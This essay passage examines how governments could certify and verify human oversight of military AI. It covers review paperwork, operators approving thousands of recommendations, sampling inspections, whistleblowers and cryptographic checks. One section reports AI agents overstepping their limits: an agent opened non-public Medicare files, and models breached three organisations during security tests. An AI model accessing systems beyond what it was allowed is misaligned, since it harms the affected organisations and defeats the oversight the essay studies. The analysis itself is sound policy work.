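The senior officials who review an autonomous weapon can hardly test its software themselves, so a Pentagon working group collects the information for them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, then responsible for the directive, said the group's job was "to essentially put the paper package together". This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the officials are approving a description of the weapon, and their approval will be wrong if the description is.

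Pressure to hurry can make such descriptions less detailed. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If testing points to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals and finish the longer-term documentation later. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force.

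Hegseth fairly argues that delay is dangerous too, since soldiers may die waiting for a working defence. But an official with doubts now has a reason to approve, because he will have to defend a refusal. The memo covers only counter-drone systems and does not change the rules for using them, so it is evidence of pressure on reviewers but not of a failed review. Hegseth had to issue a corrected copy by 10 November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

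Approval can become a formality for the operator as well. If he handles 300 recommendations from an AI system in a ten-hour shift, he has two minutes for each. If he handles 3,000, he has 12 seconds. In both cases the log will show that a human approved every action, and a minister who reads a summary of the log will see perfect compliance. American officers already sign for training that their soldiers never did, so a tired operator probably won't read every recommendation he approves.

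### When the developers do not know

Armed forces would probably keep failures of their own AI secret, so the best evidence comes from civilian incidents at two AI companies in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). If the company had certified in July that its agents had not opened anyone else's non-public files, the certificate would have been sincere but false.

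Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The breaches dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. This is weaker evidence that leaders did not know than the Medicare case, because the disclosure date does not show when the company found out.

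Neither company was operating a weapon, and a military system with a narrow task on a closed network should be easier to watch than an agent with internet access. But the companies had built these models and presumably employed people who knew how to read the logs. An armed force that buys a model may have neither advantage. Secrecy also keeps away outsiders who might notice a problem and complain.

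This kind of error is new compared with most of the historical cases. A South Korean minister could have learned about the enriched uranium by asking the head of the institute the right question. In July 2026, apparently nobody at OpenAI could have answered a question about Medicare without first going through the records and knowing what to look for.

### A statement about 200 systems

Suppose a country has 200 military AI systems, and officials report each one correctly with probability 0.99. That accuracy would be excellent by the standards of most bureaucracies. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole certificate is true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. On average, officials will report two systems incorrectly.

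Greater care would make a completely true certificate likely only if errors became very rare. Officials would have to be right about each system 99.65 per cent of the time to have an even chance of a completely true certificate. For a 90 per cent chance, they could make only about one error in 1,900 reports.

Errors are often not independent, because people in one office tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that ten offices each report 20 systems, and that each office has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the definition of oversight and getting all 20 wrong. The certificate is completely true about 90 per cent of the time. The average number of errors is two, the same as if each system had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, but a false certificate is wrong about at least 20 systems.

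Foreign governments should therefore be suspicious of a certificate that lists no exceptions, because a ministry that had really examined 200 systems would probably have found a few problems. A certificate that listed those problems and when the ministry expected to fix them would be much easier to believe, even if it looked less impressive.

### What certificates are good for

A certificate that is probably false in some detail can still be useful. An official who must sign his own name has a reason to ask questions first, and everyone knows whom to blame afterwards. The cover form of the biological weapons return has no line for a minister, so nobody senior has to take that risk. For the signature to have this effect, the certificate should state what the signatory did to check, including whom he asked and which systems he had somebody test. Otherwise he can later say that his staff misinformed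 him.

A certificate also leaves a dated record, which is much easier to disprove than a vague assurance at a summit. A defector, a journalist or the next government can compare the certificate with what they know or with the country's other statements, as anyone could have done with South Korea's false report of 1983.

The strongest argument for certificates may be that armed forces might accept them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but says political will and the loss of privacy are likely to be large obstacles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists American and allied fears of Chinese espionage among the things that could prevent China and the West from cooperating on AI. It also notes that American drug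 companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. Military software is at least as sensitive as a drug recipe, so for some years the realistic alternative to certificates may be no verification.

However, a certificate could make other governments complacent, and it may give them very little information. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival's oversight is sound. It expects a rival with sound oversight to sign 95 per cent of the time, and one with poor oversight to sign 85 per cent of the time, mostly because its leaders believe the oversight is sound. The signature should then raise the foreign government's estimate to only about 53 per cent. To be more informative, a certificate has to require something that a badly informed government would find hard to produce.

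### Catching honest mistakes

One such requirement could be an inspection by the government's own staff, who could see secrets that would be kept from foreigners. These inspectors would need clearance for every programme, the right to arrive unannounced, and a superior who does not command the people they inspect. They would also need to learn which programmes exist from somebody other than the programme managers. The budget office would be a good place to start, because even secret programmes need funding.

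The CIA's search for its toxin suggests this can work quickly, since the investigator reached the right storeroom within weeks of the first lead. But Yeltsin's choice of a weapons general to police his own colleagues shows how easily a leader can appoint the wrong person. Foreign governments would also have trouble telling a thorough inspector from an obedient one.

Inspectors could not examine every system closely, so they would have to choose some at random. Suppose that officials have misreported four of the 200 systems and inspectors check 30. They will find nothing only if all four are among the 170 they do not check. The chance of that is (170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197), or about 52 per cent, so they have about a 48 per cent chance of checking at least one misreported system.

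| Systems checked at random | Chance of including at least one of the four |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 7 | 13% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 87 | 90% |

If inspectors draw a new sample of 30 each year and nobody corrects the errors in the meantime, they have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one within three years. If an office had got all 20 of its systems wrong, they would have about a 97 per cent chance in the first year. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise an error when they see one. Inspectors who use the same mistaken definition of oversight as the office will approve all 20 systems.

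A random sample from the inventory also cannot reveal a system that is missing from it. Inspectors should visit some military units at random, write down all the software they find there, and then look for it in the inventory. Pentagon auditors do something similar with spare parts. To check a system, inspectors would have to read its file, test the installed version, go through its logs and talk to the operators without their commander in the room.

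Employees who know about a problem could save the inspectors a lot of work. A whistleblower in a secret programme needs someone with the right clearance to report to, because telling anyone else may be a crime. He also needs protection from being fired or losing his security clearance, which he may need to keep his job. A direct channel to the inspectors would also let him bypass superiors who don't want to hear about the problem.

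However, whistleblower protection would not persuade employees to come forward if they are as attached to their work as the men who kept the CIA's toxin. Whistleblowers also cannot report what an AI agent did if they have not noticed it.

A government that finds a mistake must also be able to correct it without ending up worse off. Iraq faced the cheater's dilemma, in which every admission made its earlier statements look worse. An agreement on certificates could avoid some of this by treating a correction as compliance if the government sends it within, say, 90 days of finding the error. The ministry would have to protect its own officers in the same way. If an officer damages his career by reporting that oversight has failed in six of his 200 systems, next year he will report that it works in all of them.

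A government could abuse such leniency by lying and then "discovering" the mistake just before somebody exposed it. The agreement could limit this by ending the amnesty for a system once another government had asked about it. The amnesty should probably not protect a government that corrects the same kind of error every year. But a country that never corrects anything should worry its neighbours more, since with 200 systems and frequent updates this would most likely mean that nobody was checking.

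Finally, states might accept limited foreign access where they would not accept full inspections, but they would disagree about how much to allow. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). For the imaginary list of 200 AI systems, three inspections would give a 6 per cent chance of finding an error and seven would give a 13 per cent chance, too low for either to be much good as the only safeguard. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (AMC Insights, 2026).

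Software is also harder to inspect than missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the trucks leaving each other's factories. An armed force can change a drone's software without shipping anything from a factory, and could do so an hour after inspectors leave. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that future chips might detect unauthorised code, but presents this as a subject for research.

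Foreign observers might be able to check an oversight certificate without seeing the weapons. Article VII of the draft treaty on AI chips from *If Anyone Builds It* takes a similar approach, giving inspectors only the information they need for verification and keeping military secrets from them. For oversight certificates, a government could number the systems on its secret list and give other governments a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed it. Foreign observers would then draw 30 numbers at random, and the government's own inspectors would have to check those systems and report how many had failed. The observers would learn almost nothing about the weapons, and the ministry could not steer the inspectors towards its best systems. The observers would still have to trust that the inspectors were honest and the list was complete.
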